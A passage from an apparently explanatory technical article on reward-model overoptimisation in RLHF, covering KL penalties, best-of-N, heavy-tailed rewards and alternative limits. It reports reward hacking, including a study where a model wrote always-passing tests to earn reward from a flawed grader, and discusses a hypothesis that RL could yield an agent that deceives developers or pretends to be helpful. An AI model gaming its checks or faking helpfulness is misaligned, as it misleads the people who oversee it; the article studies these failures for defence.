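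In the real experiments too, RL used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gain or the same loss, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimised. The methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy's score, though RL's gold score reached a somewhat higher peak.

Larger proxies were more robust to optimization. In the RL runs, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell as the proxies grew. Small changes in β have a large effect. In the example above, reducing β from 0.2 to 0.15 raises the peak from 0.90 to 1.55 and moves it from 20 to 106 nats.

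More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not change the gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different ones improved it substantially.

A generator with 6 billion parameters started with better responses than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also about the same. This is some evidence that a bigger generator doesn't automatically exploit a reward model more, although the study compared only two sizes. The researchers add that these trends may not hold for systems capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, which theirs were not.

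In this experiment, the KL penalty that is standard in RLHF improved gold scores no more than stopping training early would have. At any given KL divergence, the generators trained with a penalty had higher proxy scores than the one trained without it, but their gold scores were no better. All the runs followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, and those with a penalty stopped at a lower KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding could depend heavily on their training settings.

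The researchers attribute most of the fall in the gold score to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data.

Individual responses can also be more erratic than averages show. One test, which used a proxy reward model with 12 million parameters, gave the generator the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| N | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
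| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole that lets water in and damages vehicles | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Ten samples were enough to find the right answer, but selecting from more samples replaced it with wrong answers in fluent English. The gold model also scored the pothole answer above the sponge one, so its score is not the same as true quality. The experiment therefore can't detect errors that the proxy and the gold model share, or errors in human labels, such as the preference for copied sentences.

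### Do the curves hold up elsewhere?

The same broad pattern appears with other judges. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human comparisons in half and trained one reward model on each half. They used one model to train the generator and the other only to test it. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the first model's scores no longer came with gains in the second's.

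Rafailov and colleagues tested generators trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score. The RL formula fitted these results too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Training too hard evidently makes outputs worse even without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took up a question that the 2022 study had left open: how much movement away from the reference model a given number of comparisons can support. Their theory treats the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence allowed, and p the share of all responses that suit a given prompt, the average gain in true reward is at most

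σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Allowing more divergence can bring more reward while K is the smaller of the two terms. Beyond that point, the comparisons contain no information that would make further divergence useful. If 1% of responses suit any given prompt, 600 comparisons can support about 2.6 nats of useful divergence and 300,000 can support about 8.7, so 500 times the data supports only about three times as much.

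To test this, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N could reach. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form remains uncertain for that proxy. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. The trend also held when noise reversed a third of the labels.

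Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from an unchanged model rather than training a generator with RL, so none of their tests reached text like the 250-nat summaries. Their result is a good guide to how slowly extra comparisons help, but a weaker guide to how bad outputs get after the peak.

### Which failures would a measure of drift catch?

A developer can measure how far the generator has drifted by its KL divergence from the reference model or, for a single response, by the log ratio of the two models' probabilities. Neither measure requires knowing what the reward model has got wrong. Both should detect most unreadable text, because the reference model gives it a tiny probability.

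Repetition may be a partial exception. Stiennon and colleagues note that beam search, a method that looks for highly probable text, can produce repetitive output. A language model can therefore give a loop a higher probability than a reader would expect, at least once the loop has started.

The KL divergence is an average, so it can also miss rare unreadable text. If gibberish goes from one response in a million to one in a hundred, the divergence may rise by only 0.08 nats. Each gibberish response would have a log ratio of about 9, so checking responses one by one would work better.

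How far formulaic text drifts from the base model's distribution depends on how unusual the formula is. The misspelled Reddit summaries would stand out under any measure of drift, but copying would not. On news articles, the share of copied sentences rose from 8.3% to 97.5%. If nothing else about the text changed, that shift would add only about 2.3 nats of KL divergence per sentence. With the penalty weight of 0.1 that Ziegler and colleagues used for news, this would reduce the reward by 0.23 points per sentence, on a scale where the standard deviation was 1. If the reward model favored copying, the gain in reward could easily outweigh that penalty. In the run with the sign error, a working KL penalty also failed to stop the generator from converging on explicit text.

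Misleading text is the hardest to catch by checking its probability under the reference model, because that model already produces plenty of it. A high probability doesn't mean that a response is good. When labellers compared pairs of summaries from the generators that Stiennon and colleagues had trained with human feedback, they agreed with the supervised model's probabilities no more than half the time. The reward models' preferences still matched the labellers' 62% of the time. Developers need a fresh judgement of quality to find responses that are fluent but bad, either from people or from a reward model that the generator was not trained against.

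## How does the KL penalty keep a generator near the base model?

The KL penalty lowers the generator's reward for writing responses that are now more likely than they were under the reference model. For any reward and penalty weight, an exact formula gives the generator with the highest reward after the penalty. The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. It also gives how large an error in the reward model must be to overcome the penalty.

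### The best generator without a penalty

If RL maximises only the average reward and one response to a prompt has the highest score, the best generator writes that response every time, because any other response would lower the average. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse. If several responses tie for the top score, the best generator writes only those, in any proportions. A generator that always gives the same correct answer then gets the same average reward as one that gives every correct answer in the same proportions as the base model (Dymetman, 2026, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*).

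Distribution collapse is a separate problem from reward hacking. Korbak and colleagues argue that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training had explored every possible text. They concede that someone who wants a summary or a translation may need only the best one, but a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and a model's most likely output is often poor. They cite earlier studies, on tasks from translation to code generation, in which maximising a reward made text less fluent and less varied.

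### The best generator with a penalty

With the penalty, the generator maximises

J(π) = average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ ρ),

where π is the generator, ρ is the reference model and the average runs over the generator's own responses. The KL divergence is also an average over those responses, so the two terms combine into one:

J(π) = −β × average of log( π(y | x) / [ρ(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)] ).

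The expression in square brackets is almost a probability distribution over responses, except that it doesn't sum to 1. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x) = Σ ρ(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β), fixes that and gives

π*(y | x) = ρ(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

In terms of π*, the objective becomes

J(π) = β × log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every generator. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the one best generator. Dymetman adds the condition that the scores must have an upper limit, because otherwise Z(x) could be infinite.

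Solving the formula for the reward gives r(x, y) = β × log(π*(y | x)/ρ(y | x)) + β × log Z(x). The first term on the right is the implicit reward.

### The reward as evidence

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which gives every possibility a probability before any evidence comes in. It multiplies each probability by how well that possibility fits the evidence, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Korbak and colleagues observe that π* has this form, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

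In their example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, exp(r) is that probability, and π* is the reference model's distribution given that the text is inoffensive. If one reply is 90% likely to be inoffensive and another 30%, training triples the odds of the first against the second. With β = 0.5, training multiplies those odds by nine, which is equivalent to conditioning on two independent judgments that the text is inoffensive.

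The same interpretation applies to a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula, since exp(r(x, A) − r(x, B)) is then the odds that a person prefers A to B. If people prefer A three times in four, the odds are 3 to 1, and training with β = 1 triples A's probability relative to B's. With β = 0.1, the factor is 3 to the tenth power, or 59,049, so a mild preference under a weak penalty has the same effect as a near-certain preference at β = 1.

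The Bayesian view separates choosing a target distribution from reaching it. RL is one way to approximate the target. Another is to draw samples from the unchanged model and discard the unacceptable ones. Korbak and colleagues argue that RLHF works because it matches a target distribution, rather than because it maximises reward. They say that maximising reward alone makes text degenerate, while methods that match a target distribution without RL do well. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), extends the idea to pretraining. In its experiments, training a model from the start on internet text labelled with scores for how well it fits human preferences worked better than the other pretraining objectives tested.

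### How training applies the penalty

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log ratio between the generator and the base model is a sum with one term per token. In Lambert's code, the generator produces a response, and both models then compute the probability of each token in it. Subtracting the base model's log probabilities from the generator's gives the penalty before weighting.

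The KL penalty can also raise the reward for a single token. If the generator gives the token a probability of 0.2 and the reference model gives it 0.4, the log ratio is −0.69, and at β = 0.1 the reward rises by 0.07. Only the average log ratio over many responses has to be zero or more.

Many RL programs use another estimate of the KL divergence, which has the same average as the plain log ratio but is never negative. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports better results with the log ratio. Its method uses the penalties on later tokens to decide how much credit each token deserves, and an estimate that is never negative can't distinguish helpful departures from the base model from harmful ones, because it penalizes both.

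### When does an error beat the penalty?

An example with three possible responses shows how the formula behaves when the reward model scores one of them wrongly. An ordinary answer has a probability of 0.9 under the base model, and its true quality and score are both 1. A good answer has a probability of 0.1, and its true quality and score are both 2. The third response is a degenerate string with a probability of one in a million. Its true quality is −5, but the reward model gives it a score of 8.

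| β | Ordinary answer | Good answer | Degenerate string | Average score | Average true quality | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 10% | 0.0001% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 76.7% | 23.2% | 0.09% | 1.24 | 1.23 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 71.7% | 27.8% | 0.5% | 1.31 | 1.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 31.7% | 26.0% | 42.3% | 4.22 | −1.28 | 5.4 |
| 0.25 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | over 99.99% | 8.00 | −5.00 | 13.8 |

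At β = 1, the three weights are 0.9 × e ≈ 2.446, 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.739 and 0.000001 × e⁸ ≈ 0.003. Dividing each by their sum, 3.188, gives the percentages. Average quality is highest near β = 0.8. When β drops to 0.6, the string has only 7.5% of the probability, but average quality has fallen to 0.89, below the reference model's.

When β = 0.5, the string's probability stops at 42% because all three outputs then have the same net reward, 1.52, and the generator can't gain by shifting probability between them. The string scores 8, but its penalty is 0.5 × log(0.423/0.000001) ≈ 6.48. The good answer scores 2 and loses 0.48 to the penalty. The ordinary answer scores 1 and gains 0.52 because it is less likely than it was under the base model.

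The general rule follows from dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another, which cancels Z(x). The best generator writes a bad response more often than a good one when

r(x, bad) − r(x, good) > β × log(ρ(good | x)/ρ(bad | x)).

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) states the same relation for any two responses and tests it in a small simulation, where a likely group of outputs had a reward of 0.75 and an unlikely group had a reward of 1. According to the relation, the generator's preference should switch from the likely group to the unlikely one as β falls below about 0.132. In the simulation, it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

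In the three-answer example, the string outscores the good answer by 6 points and the log ratio of their base probabilities is 11.5, so the string becomes more probable than the good answer once β falls below 0.52. If the reference model wrote the string once in a billion tries instead of once in a million, the threshold would be 0.33, and at β = 0.5 the string would have only 0.07% of the probability. The protection therefore depends on how little probability the reference model gives bad texts and on how many of them the reward model overrates. A thousand equally overrated strings, each with a base probability of one in a billion, together get as much probability as one such string at one in a million.

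These figures describe the generator that is optimal under the training objective, which training may never reach. In 100,000 responses from the reference model, the string has less than a 10% chance of appearing once. A short run could miss it and end with a better generator than the optimum at β = 0.5, but training longer or searching more efficiently removes that accidental protection.

The right β also depends on the reference model. Dymetman calculates it for a reward that is 1 for valid responses and 0 for all others. If the target is 90% valid responses, β should be 0.23 when 10% of the reference model's responses are valid and 0.45 when half are. A developer who keeps the same β after switching to a stronger base model is therefore training toward a different share of valid responses.

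### How far can the reward move?

Best-of-N sampling has no penalty term, but N itself limits how far the distribution can move. Rank all possible responses by score, and let v be the share of the reference model's responses that score lower than a given one. For a response drawn from the reference model, v is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws, its density is N × v^(N−1), and the KL divergence between these two distributions is

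∫ N v^(N−1) × log(N v^(N−1)) dv = log N − (N − 1)/N,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. For N = 16 this is about 1.8 nats. The calculation assumes that no two draws tie. When they can, the formula is only the upper bound that Beirami and colleagues proved.

Selection also can't make any response more than N times as likely as before. In the three-answer example, best-of-16 returns the degenerate string about 16 times in a million and the good answer 81% of the time, for an average quality of 1.81 at a divergence of 1.4 nats. No value of β does nearly as well in this example, because the penalised optimum multiplies the string's probability by an exponential of its score. Best-of-N depends only on the string's rank, so a score of 8 does no more damage than a score of 3. Best-of-N would need about 550,000 draws per prompt to select the string 42% of the time.

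For RL, a limit on the gain in expected reward follows from the formula for J(π). Since KL(π ‖ π*) is never negative, J(π) is at most β × log Z(x). Writing K for the generator's KL divergence from the reference model, this means that

average reward ≤ β × K + β × log Z(x)

for every positive β. How large log Z(x) can be depends on how often the reference model writes responses with extreme scores. Suppose these are at least as rare as in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. (This is a "thin tail", or in technical terms a sub-Gaussian distribution.) Then β × log Z(x) is at most the reference model's average reward plus σ²/(2β). The choice β = σ/√(2K) gives the tightest limit:

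gain in average reward ≤ σ × √(2K).

At 1.8 nats, the average reward can rise by at most 1.9 standard deviations. Best-of-16 nearly reaches that limit when scores are normally distributed, since the best of 16 draws averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If true quality also has thin tails, the same limit applies to its negative, so average quality can't fall by more than σ × √(2K), where σ is now the standard deviation of quality. In that case, a small KL divergence limits the harm from any error in the reward model.

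When scores are exactly normally distributed, the penalised optimum reaches the limit for every β, so its gain is proportional to √K. Korbak and colleagues mention that Bai and colleagues found that reward was roughly linear in √K during RLHF, which the Bayesian view did not yet explain. The normal case suggests one explanation, although a generator in mid-training may not be optimal for any β.

The degenerate string in the example is far outside these assumptions. The reference model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the string scores 23 standard deviations above their mean. At β = 0.5 the average score rises by 3.1, three times the limit for σ = 0.3. Heavy-tailed errors, which are large more often than normally distributed errors, therefore need separate treatment.

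### Why the penalty tolerates lost variety

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the penalty into two parts:

−KL(π ‖ ρ) = entropy of π + average of log ρ(y | x).

Entropy measures how varied the generator's text is. The second part measures how probable that text is under the reference model. It has no lower limit, so a generator that often writes extremely improbable text can lose an arbitrarily large amount of reward.

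The KL penalty for lost variety is usually modest. A generator that drops half of the reference model's responses and keeps the rest in their old proportions has a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. One that keeps only a hundredth has a divergence of 4.6 nats, which reduces the reward by 0.46 points at β = 0.1. The penalty is modest because the divergence is averaged over the generator's own text, where the missing responses never appear. The opposite direction, KL(ρ ‖ π), is averaged over the reference model's text, so it becomes infinite if the generator completely drops even one of the reference model's responses. Lambert calls the direction used in RLHF the reverse KL.

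*ARMOR* (2026) measured both the reverse and forward KL during training. It reports that raising β greatly reduced the reverse KL, which the penalty measures, while the forward KL fell much more slowly. The generator still lost ways of reasoning that the reference model had.

Whether the penalty prevents collapse depends partly on what counts as collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that the penalised optimum can't collapse, because exp(r/β) is never zero and so every response the reference model might write keeps some probability. The work of GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that this probability may be too small to matter. When β = 0.001, which they call a common setting, a response that scores 0.1 higher than one equally likely under the reference model becomes e¹⁰⁰ times as likely, or more than 10⁴³ times. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse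 in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the expected reward itself, and the penalty only counteracts that pressure. That seems right, and it means that the amount of variety that survives depends on β and on the scale of the rewards.

If two correct answers earn the same reward, the optimal generator keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model, whatever the penalty's weight β. Equal rewards therefore don't restore variety. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to print either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across a range of β values and random seeds, every run but one produced a generator that printed only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model favoured. The optimal generator would still have printed some 2s unless the base model's preference was extreme, so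 the training process probably contributed to the loss of variety.

Dymetman suggests why training might fall short of the optimum. Every network limits which distributions a generator can represent, and always writing one valid response is much easier to learn than writing all of them in the right proportions. Dymetman's test case has sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, which are valid if the first and last match. The generator chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it can't check the first token when it picks the last. At β = 0.2 it wrote 000, 111 or 222 97% of the time, and at β = 0.1 it wrote 000 alone 97% of the time. Valid sequences that mixed two digits had nearly vanished, though they make up about half of the valid text that the base model writes. In this case, keeping variety meant giving up nearly all the gain in validity, since the generator that best covered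 the valid sequences within the same limits produced valid sequences only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the base model.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in a study of path-finding. The variety of the generator's outputs kept falling when there was no KL penalty. Adding the penalty preserved more variety but made the generator less accurate on its training problems, and it helped only if the base model was already fairly capable.

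According to GX-Chen and colleagues, penalising the forward KL leads to a different optimum, which can also concentrate on one group of responses. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* compared the two directions on mathematics problems. The reverse KL worked better, probably because the forward KL kept the text more varied than was useful.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward instead. Their method, MARA, takes the responses that score above a threshold and picks the one most likely under the reference model as an anchor. It then replaces each of those responses' scores with the anchor's score plus β times the log of the ratio of the anchor's probability to the response's probability, both under the reference model. At the resulting optimum, all responses above the threshold are equally likely. In a test on creative questions, generators trained with MARA on one reward model scored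 1.45 and 1.60 on a second reward model, depending on the direction of the KL penalty. Two standard methods scored 1.28 and 1.32.

But MARA removes the reference model's influence where a reward model might be wrong. In the three-answer example with β = 1 and a threshold of 2, the degenerate string would become as likely as the good answer. The string's share would rise from 0.09% to 19%, and average quality would fall to 0.06. Nothing like this happened in the test, perhaps because the generator rarely or never produced such strings. MARA looks safest where a program can check the answers.

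### Is the result just a conditioned base model?

If the optimum is a Bayesian update of the base model, a generator trained with RLHF might still be a text predictor, now predicting a particular kind of text. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They worry that training might instead turn the predictor into an agent that pursues its own goal, possibly while deceiving its developers. If the hypothesis holds, developers can make a generator safer by choosing carefully what to condition it on, but changing the condition may not change an agent's goal.

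The mathematics partly supports the hypothesis. For a reward of 1 or 0, Dymetman proves that π* approaches the base model conditioned on valid responses as β approaches zero. The KL divergence stays below log(1/p), where p is the share of the base model's responses that are valid, so if one response in ten is valid, the limit is 2.3 nats. In practice, however, a small β also drives generators towards a few responses, so training is most likely to miss the conditioned distribution at the values of β where π* should be closest to it.

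Hubinger and colleagues call their hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain" and describe two ways it could fail. First, a model that predicts text by goal-directed people needs internal machinery for planning, and RL might strip away the rest of the prediction and use that machinery directly to choose what to write. Second, it might be simpler for a network to encode an agent that has an easily described goal and works out what earns reward than to encode a complicated condition such as "text by a helpful assistant". They think a KL penalty or mixing pretraining text into the RL stage should make the first failure less likely, because the model then has to stay good at general prediction.

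Even if the hypothesis is true, developers may not know which condition they have imposed. Training for helpfulness could produce text by a helpful AI or by an AI pretending to be helpful, and both would earn the reward. Hubinger and colleagues suggest building the reward from the logarithm of a person's probability estimate, so that the condition has a clear meaning, or at least limiting the reward's range. In the three-answer example, capping scores at 3 would reduce the string's share at β = 0.5 from 42% to 0.003%.

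They also see lost variety as evidence that RLHF models depart from the Bayesian optimum and might do so in other, more worrying ways. But they think losing variety may sometimes make a model safer, because a pretrained model spreads its probability widely enough to write things that no person would, and a narrower generator does so less often.

The formal result applies only when training uses an explicit KL penalty and reaches the optimum. Gao and colleagues found that such a penalty improved the gold score no more than stopping training early did. Hubinger and colleagues infer that the kind of restraint may not matter much, as long as there is some. They add that this finding is about how much reward a generator earns, while their hypothesis is about how it behaves in new situations.

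Even if the conditioning hypothesis is true, errors in the reward model can still degrade the generator's output. In the three-answer example with β = 0.25, the generator is an exact Bayesian update of the reference model, yet it writes the degenerate string more than 99.99% of the time.

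## When does the KL penalty fail, and what other limits on the generator have been tried?

A generator can exploit the reward even when its KL divergence from the reference model is small. It can occasionally write a response that the reward model greatly overrates, or switch to a simple habit that adds a lot to the KL divergence when it starts but little as it continues. A penalty strong enough to prevent both may also stop the generator from learning much. Researchers have therefore tried other limits, including harsher penalties, capped rewards and training methods that replace RL.

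### Rare responses with huge scores

Suppose the reference model writes a certain response once in a billion tries. The generator learns to write it 1% of the time and keeps everything else in the old proportions. The KL divergence is then

0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.000000001) + 0.99 × log 0.99 ≈ 0.161 − 0.010 = 0.151 nats.

With β = 0.1, the KL penalty for this change is 0.015, so the change increases the penalized reward if the response scores more than 1.5 points above average. If the response scores 1,000 points above average, the average reward before the penalty rises by 10, and the penalty is still 0.015.

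A reward is heavy-tailed if the chance of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the rewards of the reference model's responses are heavy-tailed, then for any average reward, however high, and any positive KL divergence from the reference model, however small, some generator reaches that reward within that divergence.

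The proof works by raising the probability of scores above t to c/t, where c is a constant. This adds at least about c to the average reward, and the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. For example, suppose scores exceed t with probability 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses, and raising their share to 1% adds at least 10 to the average reward with a divergence of 0.15 nats. Scores above a million occur once in 10¹⁸ responses, and raising their share to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, but with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If scores exceeded t with probability e⁻ᵗ instead, the distribution would not be heavy-tailed, and getting the same gain from scores above 1,000 would require a divergence of almost 10 nats.

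If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed and true quality is not, nearly all of the gain in reward can come from errors. The generator's reward can then grow without limit while its responses are on average no better than the reference model's. "Catastrophic" is a slightly misleading word for this, because average quality can't fall far when the KL divergence from the reference model is close to zero. The developer loses the whole benefit of training, but most responses stay the same.

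However, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward model's errors have light tails and are independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty raises the average quality of the best generator without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit.

To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 2 7B Chat were roughly normally distributed, so they had light tails. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with high scores. The best one they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its probability under the chat model was about one in 10⁵⁸². Writing it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

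This is good evidence that these two reward models don't have the problem, although a better search might have found higher scores. The gibberish in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* did outscore good answers on a newer reward model, but the theorem applies only if such text is also likely enough under the reference model.

Overoptimisation happens even when the reward model's errors have light tails. Kwa and colleagues think this is because the errors depend on quality. In one example, quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 2 for responses within one standard deviation of average quality, and it scores all other responses perfectly. All the tails are light, and the errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet the responses with the most extreme scores are nearly all mediocre ones with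 large errors, so their average quality approaches zero, the same as before selection.

A developer can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward or rescaling it to a fixed range. If rewards run from 0 to R and the KL penalty has weight β, the optimal generator makes no response more than exp(R/β) times as likely as it was before training. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is about 22,000, so a string that had a one-in-a-billion chance appears at most about once in 45,000 responses. With β = 0.05, the limit is 485 million, and the same string could make up about a third of all responses. A cap therefore works only if β is large enough relative to the range of rewards.

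Capping also removes real differences between rewards beyond the cap. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, whose true rewards are heavy-tailed. With capped rewards, a large loss and a ruinous one would score the same. This seems to matter less for chatbot answers, since few are a thousand times better than a good one.

### A base model is only an approximation of people

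Even a perfect limit on distance from the base model may not keep a generator close to the people whose text the base model learned from. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) starts from a property of KL divergence. Suppose a person never takes some action, but a model trained to imitate that person gives it a probability of one in a thousand. A generator identical to the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes does what the person never would.

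In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't reliably predict what people would do, so it has to spread its probability over many actions, including some that nobody would take. RL can then raise the probability of whichever of those actions earns the most reward.

The paper proves a version of this for an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of people's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program, there is a variant that behaves identically until some event happens for the first time and then maximises reward. Both fit all past data equally well, so a variant that is 20 bits longer has about a millionth of the original's weight (2⁻²⁰). A generator that adopts the variant's behaviour therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats, however long it continues. More training data doesn't rule out the variant, because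 the triggering event has still not happened. The number of simple events that have never happened does fall, but extremely slowly.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral 8x7B, an open base model. The generator played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral model played the student. The generator's reward, from 0 to 1, was a small classifier's rating of how positive the student's replies were. The network's design, rather than a penalty, kept the KL divergence over the whole conversation below a fixed limit of 10 or 20 nats.

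With a KL budget of 20 nats, the generator learned to leave the teacher's turns empty. The student's replies were then empty too, and an empty reply scored 0.5, which was apparently better than the student's usual replies. Nearly all the KL divergence came at the start, because once a few turns had been empty, Mixtral also predicted more empty turns. The generator switched from double to single line spacing to fit more empty turns into the 256 tokens. With 10 nats, it left the teacher's turns empty less consistently. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained model's conversations to the 10-nat generator's 84.7% of the time and to the 20-nat generator's 88.7% of the time.

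A KL budget of 10 nats allows roughly the behaviour that the base model shows once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the generator was closer to the base model than to people. They also found that, at the same total budget, longer conversations had at least as large a share of empty turns as shorter ones. Developers who look only at the divergence per token could miss this, because the divergence is incurred once and then averaged over more tokens.

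The theory concerns an imitator that nobody could build, and the experiment supports only part of it. The silent teacher shows that RL can exploit simple patterns that the base model readily continues, but not that the highest-reward behaviour is generally simple, which the theory also requires. Silence is also a mild failure, but the result explains how a generator can fall into a repetitive loop under a fairly tight limit.

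Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible explanation gives it. If three plausible explanations give an action 10%, 2% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. As long as the true explanation is among the plausible ones, a generator within 10 nats of this imitator is also within 10 nats of the people it imitates. Nobody yet knows how to approximate such an imitator at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues add that any limit of this kind could hold back a system that would otherwise exceed human ability.

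### Safety against learning

A strong KL penalty can prevent exploits simply by keeping the generator from changing. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems using a grader with a known flaw. The grader let the model define its own testing function and gave full reward if that function ran without an error, so an empty test earned as much as a correct solution. The reward therefore came from a faulty automatic check, not a learned reward model.

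The researchers trained the generator under one system prompt (the standing instructions placed before each problem) and tested it under four. They counted a response as hacking if it defined a test that always passes and its solution was wrong.

| Model | Accuracy, training prompt | Hacking, training prompt | Accuracy, default prompt | Hacking, default prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.0% | 0% | 43.3% | 0% |
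| RL, no penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% | 43.3% | 41.8% |
| RL, ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0% | 42.0% | 0% |
| RL, KL penalty under the default prompt | 44.2% | 0.2% | 45.1% | 0% |

Without a KL penalty, the generator hacked in 53.6% of its responses even when the system prompt forbade it. A KL penalty strong enough to stop the hacking also left accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's under every prompt.

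In the researchers' own method, shown in the last row, the generator still learns under the training prompt, but the KL penalty applies to responses it writes under the default prompt, which has no special instructions. This discourages changes that spread to the model's general behaviour and leaves more room for learning the task. Hacking fell even under the training prompt, where no penalty applied. Zhao and colleagues suggest that RL can reinforce an exploit only after the generator happens to try it, and that the penalty made such attempts rarer. The method requires writing and checking extra responses during training.

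The differences in hacking are far too large to be due to chance, but the differences in accuracy are less certain. Under the training prompt, the accuracy of RL without a penalty had a standard deviation of 6.3 points, which is larger than the accuracy gap between it and RL with the ordinary penalty. The exploit was also conspicuous and never used by the untrained model, so it was easy for any penalty on unusual text to discourage.

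### Penalising large probability ratios

The KL penalty grows with the logarithm of the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities, so a ratio of ten million costs little more than a ratio of a million. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose adding a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ ρ) = ½ × Σ ρ(y) × (π(y)/ρ(y) − 1)².

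The two measures treat the same changes very differently:

| Change in the generator | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| A gibberish response goes from one in a billion to 1% | 0.15 | 50,000 |
| A rare correct answer goes from 0.1% to 50% | 2.8 | 125 |
| Flattering answers go from 10% to 90% | 1.8 | 3.6 |

The chi-squared divergence also has a direct connection to the accuracy of the reward model. The reward model's average error on the generator's text equals its average error on the reference model's text when each response counts in proportion to its probability ratio. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it follows that

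average error on the generator's text ≤ √(1 + 2χ²) × typical error on the reference model's text,

where the typical error is the root mean square. If the typical error is 0.1 and the chi-squared divergence is 4, the average error on the generator's text is at most 0.3. The comparisons used to train the reward model have to come from the reference model for this to be useful, so the guarantee relies on the tie through data as well as on the penalty.

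If rewards range from 0 to R, the best generator under the combined penalty makes no response more than about 1 + R/β times as likely as it was before RLHF. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, this limit is roughly 21 times, compared with 485 million times under the KL penalty alone.

The paper compares the two penalties in an example with four responses. Their probabilities under the reference model are 50%, 5%, 5% and 40%, and their true rewards are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. By chance, the comparisons include neither of the 5% responses, and the reward model swaps their rewards. With β = 0.1, the best generator under the KL penalty writes the 5% response whose true reward is 0 94% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.03. Under the combined penalty, the best generator writes that response 26% of the time and the first response 72% of the time, for an average of 0.36. The reference model averages 0.30.

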